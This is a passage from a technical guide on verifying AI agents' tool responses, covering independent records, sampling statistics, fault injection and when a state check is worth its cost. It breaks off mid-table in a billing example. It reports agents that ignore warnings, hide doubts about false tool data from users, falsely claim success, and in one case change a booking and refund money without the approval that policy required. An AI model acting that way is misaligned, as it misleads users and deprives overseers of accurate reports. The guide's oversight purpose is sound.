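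### Newer models and plausible answers

Later results suggest that better models still accept plausible wrong data. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, asked agents how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. The faulty service might ignore a condition and return a normal-looking count. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a wrong count in 89.4% of these runs, GPT-5.6 Terra in 62.3% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 59.0%. When the service worked, Sol scored highest of the three, at 98.6%.

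Careless reading doesn't explain this, because nothing in a single response gave the fault away. An agent could find it only by asking more questions. For two conditions A and B, the counts must satisfy

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

Suppose the catalogue has 120 tumour samples, of which 45 passed quality control and 75 did not. Queries for all the tumour samples, those that passed and those that did not should return 120, 45 and 75, with the last two counts adding up to the first. If the service ignores the quality condition, all three queries return 120 and the counts no longer add up. A reviewer can run the same test on a query in the log, provided that the data hasn't changed and every record has a value for the field being tested.

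Even when warned, agents often gave wrong answers. When the harness ran this check and told seven open-weight models that a count had failed it, they still reported the count in 64.4% of runs. Sol responded much better, with wrong answers falling to 11.3% of runs, but Terra was still wrong in 53.9% and Luna in 63.2%. A log can therefore contain a warning followed by a confident answer from an agent that ignored it.

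The researchers also tested agents on nine real public APIs and gave them documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. The services ignored the unknown filter, and the three GPT-5.6 models reported a wrong count in 57.8% of runs. With correct documentation, they made no mistakes.

Sometimes an agent notices a problem and doesn't mention it to the user. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the tool results that 14 models received. On average, the models adopted plausible false search results in 68.0% of cases, though GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 did so in roughly half. Across the search and calculation tests, only 4.2% of the answers that used false content included a warning to the user.

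The models' reasoning was sometimes more revealing. When two Qwen models gave the tool's false calculation as their answer, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of runs. Two small GPT-5.4 models rarely mentioned one, although only summaries of their reasoning were available. If the log contains reasoning, the reviewer should read it around important calls, but finding no doubts there does little to show that the agent missed the problem.

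Most models also made extra calls after a tool returned a false calculation, but Kaynar and colleagues' agents did not do so after receiving partial data. A model can often estimate the result of a multiplication itself, but it needs the tool to find a company's revenue, so it has less reason to doubt the revenue figure.

### Agents that changed something

There is less evidence about responses to writes. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) tested 16 models on tasks in simulated apps. In one version, a write returned a server error that left it unclear whether the write had succeeded. The average pass rate fell from 69.5% to 56.6%, but Claude Fable 5.1 fell only from 96.6% to 96.2%, and GPT-6 Astra stayed at about 91%. The strongest models can evidently handle an uncertain write when an error draws attention to it.

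A false report of success doesn't prompt the agent to check. *Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) included tools that reported success when the requested change was missing, and tools that wrongly reported failure. Giving the agent a way to verify the outcome reduced incorrect final claims by 35 percentage points for Qwen 3.7 Plus and 48 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already avoided these claims by reporting cautiously. That caution is useful to people reading Sol's reports, but an agent can hedge without having noticed anything wrong. The study used only a few synthetic tasks.

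Many agents don't look at what they have written. *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, reports tests in which Gemini 3 Flash broke at least one rule in 21 of 43 tasks, most often by writing a file without checking it. In one task it made two calls, the second to write the results file, and never read the file back.

### The value of a complaint

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice bad tool results. Six models, the newest being Claude Haiku 4.5, worked through 24 tasks, and a separate model judged whether the agent had treated a particular tool result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, 58.8% with a plausible wrong value, and 26.8% where nothing was wrong. Instructing two of the models to check every result didn't improve detection.

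These rates show how much a reviewer can learn from the agent's reaction. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 responses contain a plausible wrong value and the other 950 are sound:

| Agent's reaction | Wrong responses | Sound responses | Share that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains | 29 | 255 | 10% |
| Says nothing | 21 | 695 | 3% |

Before considering the agent's reaction, the reviewer would put the chance of a wrong response at 5%. A complaint doubles that chance, and silence lowers it only to 3%. A complaint also usually contains something to check, such as a total that doesn't match an earlier one, which makes it more useful than the doubling alone. The agent stays silent about 21 of the 50 wrong responses, so those go undiscovered. These rates come from one set of tasks and mostly older models, so a team should measure its own.

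Asking another model to read the log may not help. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), model judges tried to identify runs in which an agent had falsely claimed success. On tasks in simulated personal apps, the best judge scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judges tended to treat long, complicated sequences of calls as signs of success. In many of the false successes, the agent had only read data before claiming to have finished. A reviewer can find these runs by checking whether the log contains a write call.

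An agent's silence about an error is stronger evidence if the agent had a chance to see the real state. *SSCBench* (2026), a study of how to interpret tests with deliberate faults, points out that later calls may reveal the real state before the agent relies on the error, afterwards, or not at all. The reviewer can look for such a call in the log. If the billing agent had read the customers' new prices before sending the notices, its silence would be some evidence, and the prices it read would be stronger evidence.

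The log contains no such read. Between "Success" and the first email, the agent received nothing that could have shown it the three unchanged prices, so it would have continued the same way whether or not the update had worked.

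## Measure how often a tool's responses are true

The company can measure how often the price-update tool's "Success" is true, which can't be inferred from the agent's silence about the update. It can draw a random sample of past "Success" responses, check each one against an independent record, and count how many the record contradicts. It can also make the tool fail on purpose to test failures too rare to turn up in a sample.

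### Choose an independent record

Most of these records have to be turned on before the job starts, and each has gaps that a reviewer could mistake for tool errors.

A database change log is the closest record of the change itself. AWS's *Change data capture for DynamoDB Streams* describes one for DynamoDB. Someone has to turn it on for each table and choose what it keeps, from just the changed item's key to the whole item before and after the change. A check on prices needs at least the version after the change, and a check for damage to other fields needs both versions. Entries appear in near-real time, but DynamoDB may delete them after 24 hours, so a reviewer of Tuesday evening's price update has to copy them by Wednesday evening. A write that doesn't change an item produces no entry. If 40 of the 500 customers already had the new price, the log would contain 460 entries even though nothing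 went wrong.

The PostgreSQL database can produce a similar stream from its write-ahead log, its running record of changes to storage. According to Crunchy Data's *Logical Decoding Concepts*, the stream contains all lasting changes to the database's tables. After a crash it may repeat recent changes, so a reviewer who doesn't remove repeats could count one refund twice. The database also keeps old log data until the stream's reader has received it, so if the reviewer forgets to delete the stream after the test, the disk can fill up and, in extreme cases, the database can shut down.

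Before version 19, PostgreSQL could produce this stream only if the server had started with a particular setting, as Sawada (2025) explains in *Toggle logical decoding dynamically based on logical slot presence*. Version 19, which PostgreSQL (2026) released on 19 November, can turn the stream on without a restart if the server uses a lower setting, `replica`. The database's own copying feature, which relies on the stream, still leaves some things out. PostgreSQL's *Restrictions* lists them, including "large objects", one of the ways to store big files, and changes to the structure of tables. An agent could therefore delete a whole column without that command reaching the copy.

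A cloud provider's audit log records requests to its services, who made them and with what parameters. AWS's log, CloudTrail, covers administrative actions by default. It omits reads and writes of individual S3 files and DynamoDB items unless the customer turns on logging for them and pays extra, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. Entries arrive about five minutes after the request on average, but AWS doesn't guarantee this, according to its *Working with CloudTrail log files*. They arrive in no particular order, and some have values removed. In an example from AWS's *Understanding CloudTrail events*, the entry for a published message includes the message's ID but hides its text, so it could be used to check that an agent published something but not what the agent wrote. S3 can also delete files under automatic expiry rules, and CloudTrail won't deliver events for those rules before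 21 December 2026. Until then, CloudTrail may show that an agent uploaded a file without showing that S3 later deleted it.

Similarly, Google Cloud always logs configuration changes, according to its *Cloud Audit Logs overview*. It logs reads and writes of customers' data only if the customer turns that logging on, except in the BigQuery database, and it doesn't log access to public resources. Google's own MCP servers also write audit entries, but a reviewer judging one of those servers should use the log of the service behind it.

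For emails, the usual record is the mail provider's delivery log. Amazon SES, AWS's email service, publishes an event at each stage of an email's progress. AWS's *Monitor email sending using Amazon SES event publishing* explains that the sender names a "configuration set" with each email, which determines which events SES publishes and where they go. The tool under test may therefore control whether its own emails leave a record, unless the company has set a default. The reviewer also has to choose the right event. SES counts an email as a "Send" even when the address is on a suppression list and SES holds the email back. A "Delivery" event is better evidence, but AWS's *Amazon SNS notification contents for Amazon SES* warns that the receiving server can accept an email and bounce it later. These events include the message ID that SES returned at sending, so the reviewer can match them to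 the tool's response if the wrapper passed the ID on.

Companies that send email from ordinary office accounts have other logs. Google Workspace's *Find messages with Email Log Search* gives a search time of one minute to one hour. The log doesn't include the text of messages or show delivery to individual members of a group address. It usually has five to seven entries per recipient, so 500 notices would produce about 3,000 entries. According to Microsoft's *Message trace FAQ*, a message sent through Exchange Online should appear in the trace within five to ten minutes.

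Operating-system tracing records what programs do, such as the files they open and the network connections they make. It suits tools that run on the company's own computers, including scripts that an agent starts from a shell, but it can't show what a remote payment provider did with a request. Linux has a built-in audit system, which some installations leave disabled. Its queue holds only 64 records by default, according to the manual page *auditctl(8)*, and records are lost when it overflows. Mirantis' *The auditd events cause ‘backlog limit exceeded’ messages* shows a machine that had lost 1,351,280 records. By default, Linux issues a warning when the system is overloaded and stops logging when the disk is full, as SUSE's *Understanding Linux Audit* explains. The reviewer should check the counter of lost records before concluding from a missing entry that the tool made no change.

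A file system snapshot preserves the files as they were at one moment. Comparing snapshots taken before and after the job reveals every file that differs, including files that no tool response mentioned. This comparison would have exposed the overwritten files in the Gemini CLI case. But it doesn't show which call made a change, and it misses any file that the agent created and then deleted during the job.

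### Check where each record comes from

Two records can both be wrong if they get their data from the same program, even when nobody is dishonest. Suppose the pricing tool counts the rows in the agent's request, writes "500 prices changed" to a history table, and returns "500 changed" to the agent. The response and the history table will match every time, even if the database rejected all 500 changes. Two records can also be missing the same data. For example, a PostgreSQL copy and the stream that feeds it may both lack large objects, so neither can be used to confirm that a tool stored one.

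You can find out what a record depends on by changing one price in a test database without using the tool. If the change appears in the record, the record draws on the database. If it doesn't, the tool probably writes the record itself.

### Draw the sample and define a mismatch

The sample has to be random. A reviewer who picks the calls that look odd may find more errors, which is useful, but the result won't show how often the tool is wrong. The procedure is:

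1. List every logged success for one operation over a fixed period, such as the past month.
2. Write down what will count as a match, a mismatch and an unknown.
3. Have software pick the sample at random from the whole list.
4. Look up each item in the independent record, once enough time has passed for the effect to appear.

Defining a mismatch before the review starts prevents the reviewer from excusing awkward cases later. For a price change, a mismatch could mean that the record shows the wrong price for the customer, or that a field the agent didn't ask to change has changed. A customer who already had the right price would count as a match, even though the change log has no entry.

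The definition also has to specify whether to count responses or individual changes. The billing job's batch update produced one response for 500 prices, three of which stayed the same. The tool's error rate was therefore 100% per response, based on a single response, and 0.6% per price. Someone deciding whether to believe "Success" needs the rate per response, since one unchanged price makes the response false. The rate per price is more useful for estimating how many customers will complain.

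The team should count unknowns separately. Suppose that 288 of 300 sampled successes match, none are mismatches, and 12 are unknown because the change log expired. The rate of false successes in the sample is 0% if the team drops the 12 and 4% if all 12 were false, and the team should report both figures. Unknowns are also unlikely to be random. An overloaded machine can lose audit records and writes at the same time, so the cases without evidence may be the most likely to be false.

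This procedure finds changes that appear in the log but not in the target. To find changes missing from the log, such as a second refund or a hidden copy of an email, the reviewer has to sample entries from the independent record and look for the call that caused each one. Calls that returned errors need a separate sample, since some may have made the change.

### From a sample to a rate

A sample with no mismatches doesn't mean that the rate is zero. If a tool's true rate of false successes is p, the chance that n independent checks find none is

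(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly

p ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 successes checked and no mismatch, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%.

That may sound low, but an agent can make many writes in one job. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of at least one false success in 40 independent writes is

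1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33

or one job in three. To bring that chance down to 5%, the rate per write would have to be about 0.13%, and it would take around 2,300 checks without a mismatch to support such a figure.

The count should be separate for each tool, operation and server version, because one tool can be reliable for single changes and poor at batches. Suppose the company's checks gave these results, with each bound calculated from the cases that were not unknown:

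| Operation | Server version | Sampled | Unknown | Mismatches | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one price | 2.3 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 1.0% |
| Change prices in a batch | 2.3 | 62 | 2 | 2 | 10.1% |
| Relabel a ticket | 1.1 | 100 | 7 | 0 | 3.2% |
| Refund a customer | 1.8 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 13.9% |

Pooling these results gives 2 mismatches in 473 settled cases, or 0.4%, but the rate for batches is about 3%. The pooled rate also doesn't show how little the company knows about refunds, where 20 checks with no mismatches are compatible with one false success in every eight. The rule of three applies only when there are no mismatches, but any statistics package can calculate the bound when there are some. One mismatch in 300 cases would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

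These formulas assume that errors are independent, but software errors often come in groups. If the 300 checks came from 30 jobs, and a fault tends to spoil a whole job, the sample is closer to 30 checks than 300, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%. Sampling a few calls from each of many days gives more information than sampling every call from one afternoon.

### Cause failures on purpose

Real failures are rare, so a random sample consists mostly of calls that worked. A tool that returns "Success" whatever happens would look excellent until the system behind it broke. Let f be the share of calls in which the target doesn't make the change, and r the share of those failures that the tool reports as successes. If the tool reports every real success correctly, the share of reported successes that are false is

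fr / (fr + 1 − f)

With f at 2% and r at 50%, the result is about 1%. You can estimate this combined figure from a random sample. To measure how the tool reports failures, which is the part that depends on its code, you can deliberately introduce faults in a test copy of the system.

| Fault | How to cause it | A truthful response | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target is down | Stop the test pricing service | An error | "Success" |
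| The target refuses one row | Include a customer whose contract fixes the price | 499 changes and one named rejection | "Success", or a count of 500 |
| The reply is late | Make the change, then hold back the pricing service's reply | Outcome unknown | "Failed", although the price changed |
| The tool lacks permission | Remove its account's right to change prices | An error that mentions permission | "Success", or an empty result |

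The fault has to occur between the tool server and its target, because interrupting the connection between the harness and the tool server tests only the harness. After each fault, the tester should check the tool's response against the test database. Ordinary calls before and after the fault confirm that the test copy works.

Testing one refused row may be enough to show how a simple wrapper handles refused rows, since the same code usually does the same thing each time. Tests of delays need to be repeated, because the outcome can depend on whether the connection breaks before, during or after the write. The tester chooses the mix of faults, so the share of tests that end in a false success doesn't estimate r in normal use.

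The test copy should run the actual server and wrapper, in the versions the company uses, with a test database or test account behind them. Testing against a simulator written from the documentation is quick and can't do any harm, but the simulator can only reproduce behaviour its author knew about. For example, the task tool that dropped Traub's custom fields had a schema that didn't mention them. A simulator written from that schema might have rejected the unknown field, and the agent's team would have concluded that mistakes of this kind produce an error. Even with the actual server and wrapper, results may not carry over if a provider's test service differs from its live one, as with Checkout.com's much shorter lifetime for idempotency keys.

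### When an estimate expires

A measured rate applies only to the software and conditions it was measured under. A new server version or wrapper can change how the tool reports failures. A changed permission can make a reliable tool start failing, and if the wrapper hides refusals, each failure is reported as a success. New rules in the target can also change the rate. For example, the batch tool's responses may all have been true until the company signed its first fixed-price contracts.

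The share of false successes can change with operating conditions, even when the code stays the same. In the formula above, if an outage doubles f from 2% to 4%, that share also doubles, to about 2%. A rate measured in a quiet month is therefore a poor estimate for a day when the database is overloaded.

After a known change to the tool, the team can repeat the fault tests the same day and start a new row in its table. A remote server can change without notice, so the team needs to keep checking a small sample of its responses indefinitely. If a silent update raises the rate of false successes to 5%, a team that checks 20 reported successes a day has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false success within three days.

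None of this protects against a server that falsifies responses selectively. If the reviewer draws the sample after the responses have arrived, the server can't tailor its responses to the sample, so the estimate is fair for that period. But the estimate doesn't apply to the next call, where there may be more to gain from a false response. The fault tests offer even less protection, because a server may detect a test account and return only true responses there.

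### How financial auditors rank evidence

Auditors have long had to judge a company's statements about its own transactions. In the United States, the PCAOB sets the rules for audits of public companies, and PCAOB's *AS 1105* ranks evidence by its source and by how the auditor obtained it. The ranking fits the billing job well:

| More reliable | Less reliable | In the billing job |
|---|---|---|
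| A knowledgeable source independent of the company | The company's own sources alone | The payment provider's ledger, over the refund tool's response |
| Evidence the auditor obtains directly | Evidence obtained indirectly | Opening the ledger with a separate login, over asking the agent to fetch it |
| Original documents | Copies and conversions | The full response at the gateway, over a summary in the transcript |
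| Information under effective controls | Information under weak controls | A log the tool's account can't edit, over one it can |

The PCAOB also warns that more evidence of the same type can't make up for poor quality, so another thousand "Success" responses from the same wrapper wouldn't help. Auditors may select specific items, such as every payment above a certain amount, but they can't project the results onto the rest. If a check can run automatically, they may test every item. A reviewer can do the same if the change log and tool log are both machine-readable, and then doesn't need to estimate how often the responses were true during the period covered.

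A tool response about a refund is outside information that has passed through an intermediary, the tool server. One of the newer auditing rules covers a similar case, in which a company receives electronic information from outside, such as a bank record, and passes it on to its auditor. The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it, and then either test whether the company modified it or test the controls that should prevent this. The rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

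Another standard, AS 2310, governs confirmation, in which an auditor writes to a third party, such as a bank, to verify a balance. Its current version applies to financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025. According to IAS Plus' *PCAOB AS 2310*, the auditor must select the items, send the requests and receive the answers. The Federal Register notice (2023) refers to enforcement actions over auditors who failed to keep control of this process. A reviewer gives up that control by asking the billing agent to confirm its own refund through the same refund tool.

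Reviewing a tool's responses differs from a financial audit in three ways. An auditor examines the company, so the company's own database counts as internal evidence. A reviewer examines a tool server, so the same database can supply an independent record if the tool can't alter its log. Auditors also look for errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, and three wrong prices would rarely qualify, though each matters to the customer who pays it. Finally, an auditor can't cut off a client's bank to see what its bookkeepers report, but a company can disconnect a test copy of a tool from a system it depends on and see what the tool reports.

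Confirmation also depends on a third party that keeps its own records. The payment provider keeps a ledger for its own business, but nobody outside the company keeps records of its support tickets, so a reviewer who doubts the relabelled ticket must check the ticket system itself.

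## Decide which responses to accept without a state check

Opening a ledger or querying a database for every tool call would take a reviewer far longer than reading the log. Reviewers should spend that time when they can't determine the outcome from the log, or when a false response is both likely enough and harmful enough to justify a check.

### Calls the log can't settle

Four conditions rule out accepting a response on the tool's word. The reviewer can go through them in this order:

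1. The response is missing or cut. Look for a full copy at the gateway or the tool server. Without one, the log has no evidence about the missing part.
2. The outcome is ambiguous, as it is after a timeout or an error that could have followed a change. Check the target before anyone retries.
3. The work is unfinished. After an "accepted" or a task status of `working`, set a date for the next check.
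4. Someone who controls the server could gain from a false response. Use a record that the server can't edit.

Even then, a check may not be worth the trouble. If a request to relabel an unimportant ticket timed out, the reviewer can record the outcome as unknown and move on, but can't record the ticket as relabelled.

### What the response contains

If none of the conditions applies, the reviewer has a complete, final report of success and knows of no reason the server would return a false one. The strength of this evidence depends on what the report contains and whether the server computed those contents from stored data or copied them from the request.

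| Content | Usual origin | How it could accompany a failed or faulty change |
|---|---|---|
| "ok" | The wrapper reached its last line | The wrapper discarded an error |
| Row count | The database, as it ran the command | The database later undid the change, or the wrapper counted the rows in the request |
| Version number | The stored record | A different field changed |
| Checksum | The data the server received or stored | The data was wrong before the upload, or the wrapper used the request |
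| Commit hash | The files and history in a commit | The commit never reached the shared repository |
| Copy of the object | The stored record, the request, or a mixture | The server built the copy and then failed to save it |

PostgreSQL's row count for an update includes matched rows whose values did not change, so running the price update twice would return 500 both times. A message on PostgreSQL's documentation mailing list says a trigger can suppress a change, which makes the count lower than the number of matched rows. In version 7 of Drupal, a system for building websites, the same update counted all matched rows on PostgreSQL but only changed rows on MySQL and SQLite, according to pancho, who documented the fix.

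A tool can also report a correct count for changes that are later lost. Databases group changes into transactions, and the changes become permanent only when the program commits the transaction. If a wrapper reads the count and then closes the connection without committing, the database discards all 500 changes.

A version number can also show whether something else wrote to the same record. If an earlier read returned version 7 and the update returned 8, the agent's write was the only one since the read. If the update returned 9, another write happened between the read and the update, and the agent may have overwritten it.

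A checksum can show that a file arrived intact. AWS's *Checking object integrity for data uploads in Amazon S3* explains that AWS's client software computes a checksum before an upload. S3 then computes its own from the data it receives and accepts the file only if the two match. But the file may have been wrong when the client read it, or may now have the wrong name. S3 also stores the checksum with the file, so a later request for the checksum may return the stored value without recalculating it. To check the data as it is now, a company can use the Compute checksum operation, which AWS says can verify stored files without downloading them.

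Git, the system most programmers use to track changes to code, computes a commit's hash from its files, its message and the previous commit's hash, among other things. A tool can't return the right hash unless something has built that commit. But the commit may exist only on the agent's machine, or lack a file the agent should have included. The reviewer can check for both problems by looking up the hash in the shared repository and listing the commit's files.

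A returned copy of an object doesn't prove that the change was saved. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026), a paper on Microsoft's ThinkingBox system for testing agents, includes a log in which an agent marks a support ticket as solved. The agent's request left the subject empty, but the response contained the ticket's original subject, so the server must have taken it from an existing record. The new status in the response is weaker evidence of what was stored, because it was also in the request. A server could read the old ticket, change the status to "solved" in memory, return the result and then fail to save it.

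A reported success is less likely to be false when the response contains better evidence of the change. In the earlier example, a tool failed 2% of the time and about 1% of its reported successes were false. If its response also included the database's row count, and only one failure in 50 came with the right count, about 0.04% of its reported successes would be false.

### When a check is worth its cost

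For calls that pass the four conditions, the reviewer should check when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a false success, d the chance that a check catches it in time, L the loss that catching it would prevent, and c the cost of the check. With p at 1% and d at 0.9, a $2,000 loss justifies spending up to

0.01 × 0.9 × $2,000 = $18

and a $5 loss justifies about 4.5 cents. If p were 0.04%, as with the row count above, the $2,000 loss would justify only about 72 cents.

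If the company has checked only a few of a tool's responses, it should use the upper bound on the mismatch rate from those checks as p. For the refund tool, 20 settled cases without a mismatch gave an upper bound of 13.9%, which would justify spending up to $250 on a state check for a $2,000 refund.

A similar rule helps in choosing between checks. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, model agents that pass work to one another and can pay for checks of different quality. A dearer check is worth its extra cost only if it catches enough extra errors. Simplified and put in the notation used here, the condition is

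p × (d₂ − d₁) × L > c₂ − c₁

Suppose rereading a refund through the same tool catches half of false successes and costs a cent, while checking the provider's ledger catches 95% and costs $1. If the chance of a false success, p, is 1%, the ledger is worth the extra 99 cents when the loss from missing one exceeds $220.

In Anand and Singh's model, one of the checks becomes less reliable when the tool does, as a reread through a faulty server would. As a fault that affects both becomes more likely, the best choice can switch to a more robust check, or to no check if the robust one takes too many resources. They tested these choices only in simulations.

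Checks can also do harm by reporting a good change as missing. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when the change was made, and F the cost of that alarm. The rule then becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × F

Suppose an agent checks refunds in a lagging copy of the ledger, where one good refund in 100 looks missing. If the agent automatically pays again, F is $2,000 and false alarms cost an average of $19.80 per check, more than the $18 the check saves. If a person reviews each alarm instead, using $5 worth of time, false alarms cost about 5 cents per check.

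Some losses, such as those from a customer's lost trust or a regulator's reaction, are hard to estimate in dollars. The reviewer can still work out how large a loss would have to be to justify a check, which is c / (p × d). A minute of a reviewer's time at $60 an hour costs $1, so at the same p and d a one-minute check is worthwhile for any loss above $111. People may agree that a regulator's complaint would be worse than losing $111 even if they can't agree on a figure for it.

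Averages are a poor guide to losses that could close the company. The rule treats a 1% chance of losing $2 million like a certain loss of $20,000, so it's safer to set an amount above which somebody always checks. One check may not be enough for such a payment. If it misses one false success in ten, about 0.1% of the payments it confirms are still false, an average loss of $2,000 on a $2 million payment. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for imperfect checks made before acting. Beyond a certain size of loss, even a favourable result doesn't justify going ahead.

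### Irreversible steps and long jobs

The value of d depends on when the check runs. If the billing agent had queried the prices before emailing the customers, it could have left out the three whose prices hadn't changed. The same query the next morning would find the same three customers, but only after they had received the wrong notice.

The check therefore belongs before the next irreversible step. If an agent copies files and then deletes the originals, the deletion could destroy the only version if the copy tool wrongly reported success. L is then the value of the files, even though repeating the copy before the deletion would have taken almost no effort.

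*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) offers modest evidence that the timing of checks can matter more than their number. Coding agents solved 76.6% of tasks when they used a verifier only in the closing phase, on 4% of their steps, and 75.0% when they used it every five steps, on 21% of their steps. The difference is small, and the verifier compared possible actions instead of examining a target system.

Losses that are too small to justify a check individually can justify one together. If the loss is 4.5 cents on each of 500 price changes, checking them all is worth up to $22.50. A single $1 query that covers all of them is worthwhile, but 500 lookups at $1 each are not.

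In other jobs, one false success spoils every later step. If each step has an error rate of ε, *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives the chance that k steps are all correct as (1 − ε)ᵏ. Suppose the agent checks after every k steps and repeats all of them if it finds an error. With the cost of one step as the unit and v as the cost of a check, the expected cost of getting k correct steps is

(k + v) / (1 − ε)ᵏ

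If the error rate ε is 1% and a check takes as much work as a step, checking after every step takes 2.02 units of work per step. Checking every ten steps takes 1.22 units, and checking every 40 steps takes 1.53. The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the check is always right, and that the agent can safely repeat its work. Those assumptions may hold for a series of updates that set prices to fixed values, but not for a series of refunds.

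### The dispute over checking every write

Some practitioners think every write should be verified. tianpan.co's *When Tools Lie* argues that a harness should not pass "success" to the model until code has read the target and confirmed the change. The model has no evidence besides the reported result, so telling it to be sceptical makes it hedge without making its conclusions more accurate. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* also recommends verifying state before an agent reports success.

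Checking the state after every response has the practical advantage of not requiring an estimate of p, which a company seldom knows for a new tool. It can also catch faults that began after the company last measured the tool.

tianpan.co's *Silent Success* seems to take the opposite view, because it treats the tool's response as the authoritative signal. But its main target is the agent that receives an error and glosses over it. It asks write tools to return a status, an identifier, a revision and any error, and it also recommends examining the target afterwards.

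One reason not to check every response is that checking adds work and delay. In Alex Wu's account of the undelivered emails, confirming delivery at least doubled the number of tool calls. To Saltzer and colleagues, doing everything three times seemed uneconomical when faults were rare, and they preferred a single check at the end. They also described receiving computers that guarantee they will act on any message they accept, which can make a further acknowledgement unnecessary in some applications. Relying on such a guarantee requires trust, which Moors considers an important criterion for deciding where a function belongs in *A critical review of “End-to-end arguments in system design”*.

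Mansoor and colleagues warn that an incomplete state check can accept a partial write, and that an overly strict one can trigger a retry when a change is slow to appear. *When Tools Lie* also acknowledges the retry problem.

Wang and colleagues measured what happens when agents check too much. Their agents relied on remembered facts, some of them out of date, which they could verify before acting. These are the results on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated apps:

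| Policy | Runs with a harmful action | Tasks completed | Average checking cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 19.5% | 35.5% | 0 |
| Check everything | 8.5% | 11.0% | 5.60 |
| Check when the result could change the decision | 10.0% | 28.0% | 2.09 |

Checking everything prevented harm but let only 55% of safe actions go ahead. But on another set of tasks, ToolSandbox, it raised completion from 68% to 75%. These checks ran before an action and could stop it. A check after a write can't stop the write, although a false alarm can still lead to a harmful retry.

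Much of the dispute depends on the cost of one check. If a harness can read a database for a tenth of a cent, then at p = 1% and d = 0.9 the read is worthwhile for any loss above 11 cents, which covers most business writes. If the check takes a minute of a reviewer's time, the threshold is $111. *When Tools Lie* is about code in the harness, where its advice is usually sound if the read reaches an up-to-date copy and an alarm doesn't trigger an automatic retry. Selective checking makes more sense when a person has to do the work, when the target can only be read through the same server, or when the effect takes days to appear.

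### A true response to the wrong change

A state check can confirm that the tool did what the agent asked, but the agent may have asked for the wrong thing. Microsoft's ThinkingBox study tested agents on 507 business workflows, such as refunds and booking changes, and graded the resulting records. In an example on Microsoft's page, an agent tells a traveller that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking doesn't contain one.

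Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 67.24% of them, the agent made at least one call that changes data, received no explicit error in its last tool response, and signalled that it had finished. A reviewer who read only the end of those logs could have accepted them all. This figure doesn't measure how often tool responses were false, because many failed runs contained an earlier error or an unsuccessful search from which the agent never recovered. A reviewer who read the whole log could have found those problems.

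In other failures, the tool responses contain no error. Microsoft found that in an average of 12.1% of failed runs, a write succeeded but the agent had used the wrong record, policy or value, or caused an unwanted effect. Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* describes a traveller who wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval, but in 15 of 20 attempts the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval, refunded money and marked the ticket as solved. The tool responses could all have been true, and a check of the room type would have passed. A reviewer needs the policy and the approval record to find the mistake.

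Such mistakes may be much more common than false responses. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the highest average score that Microsoft published, still failed about a third of its attempts. The tasks were synthetic and a single wrong field could make an attempt fail, so this rate may not apply to ordinary work. Comparing each request with the user's instructions takes little effort, so a reviewer should do it before running a state check.

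### The five calls

Applied to the billing job, the rule gives these decisions:

| Call | What the log shows | What remains open | Decision | Which check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Query customers | 500 records, no error | Whether 500 was the tool's limit | Check | Compare the identifiers with the company's accounts |
| 2. Update prices | "Success", with no count | How many prices changed | Check | Query for every customer whose price differs from the intended one |
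| 3. Email notices | "Accepted" | Delivery, and any extra recipients | Check now and later | The mail provider's delivery events and recipient fields |
| 4. Refund $2,000 | Timeout, with no key | Whether the customer received nothing, $2,000 or $4,000 | Check | The payment provider's ledger, opened with a separate login |
| 5. Relabel a ticket | "Success" | Whether the label changed | Accept | None |

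The four conditions are enough to decide three of these calls. The customer list may have been cut short, the email job is unfinished, and the refund's outcome is ambiguous.

The decision for the other two depends on cost. Suppose each wrong price costs $20 to fix and a false "Success" usually hides three, for a loss of $60. The company found two false successes in 60 settled batches. At that rate, with d at 0.9, a check is worth up to $1.80, which is more than the roughly $1 of reviewer time that one query costs. A wrong label might cost $5. Even at the labeling tool's upper bound of 3.2%, a check is worth only about 14 cents, less than the cost of opening the ticket. If the label sent a complaint to a team with a legal deadline, the loss would be larger and the reviewer should check the ticket.

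### Wording the finding

A finding should make clear what the reviewer knows and where the evidence came from. Four terms are enough:

- "Verified" means that a state check or an independent record settled the outcome, including when it showed that the change was not made.
- "Accepted on the tool's word" means that the response was complete and final, and nobody examined the target.
- "Pending" means that the effect may still appear, and the entry has a date for the next check.
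- "Unknown" means that the available evidence fits more than one outcome.

Suppose that by 10:00 on Wednesday the reviewer has made every check except the one on the refund. The review could read:

| Call | Finding |
|---|---|
| 1 | Verified: the 500 customer identifiers match Tuesday's accounts. |
| 2 | Verified: 497 prices changed. C-0112, C-0287 and C-0431 kept their old prices. |
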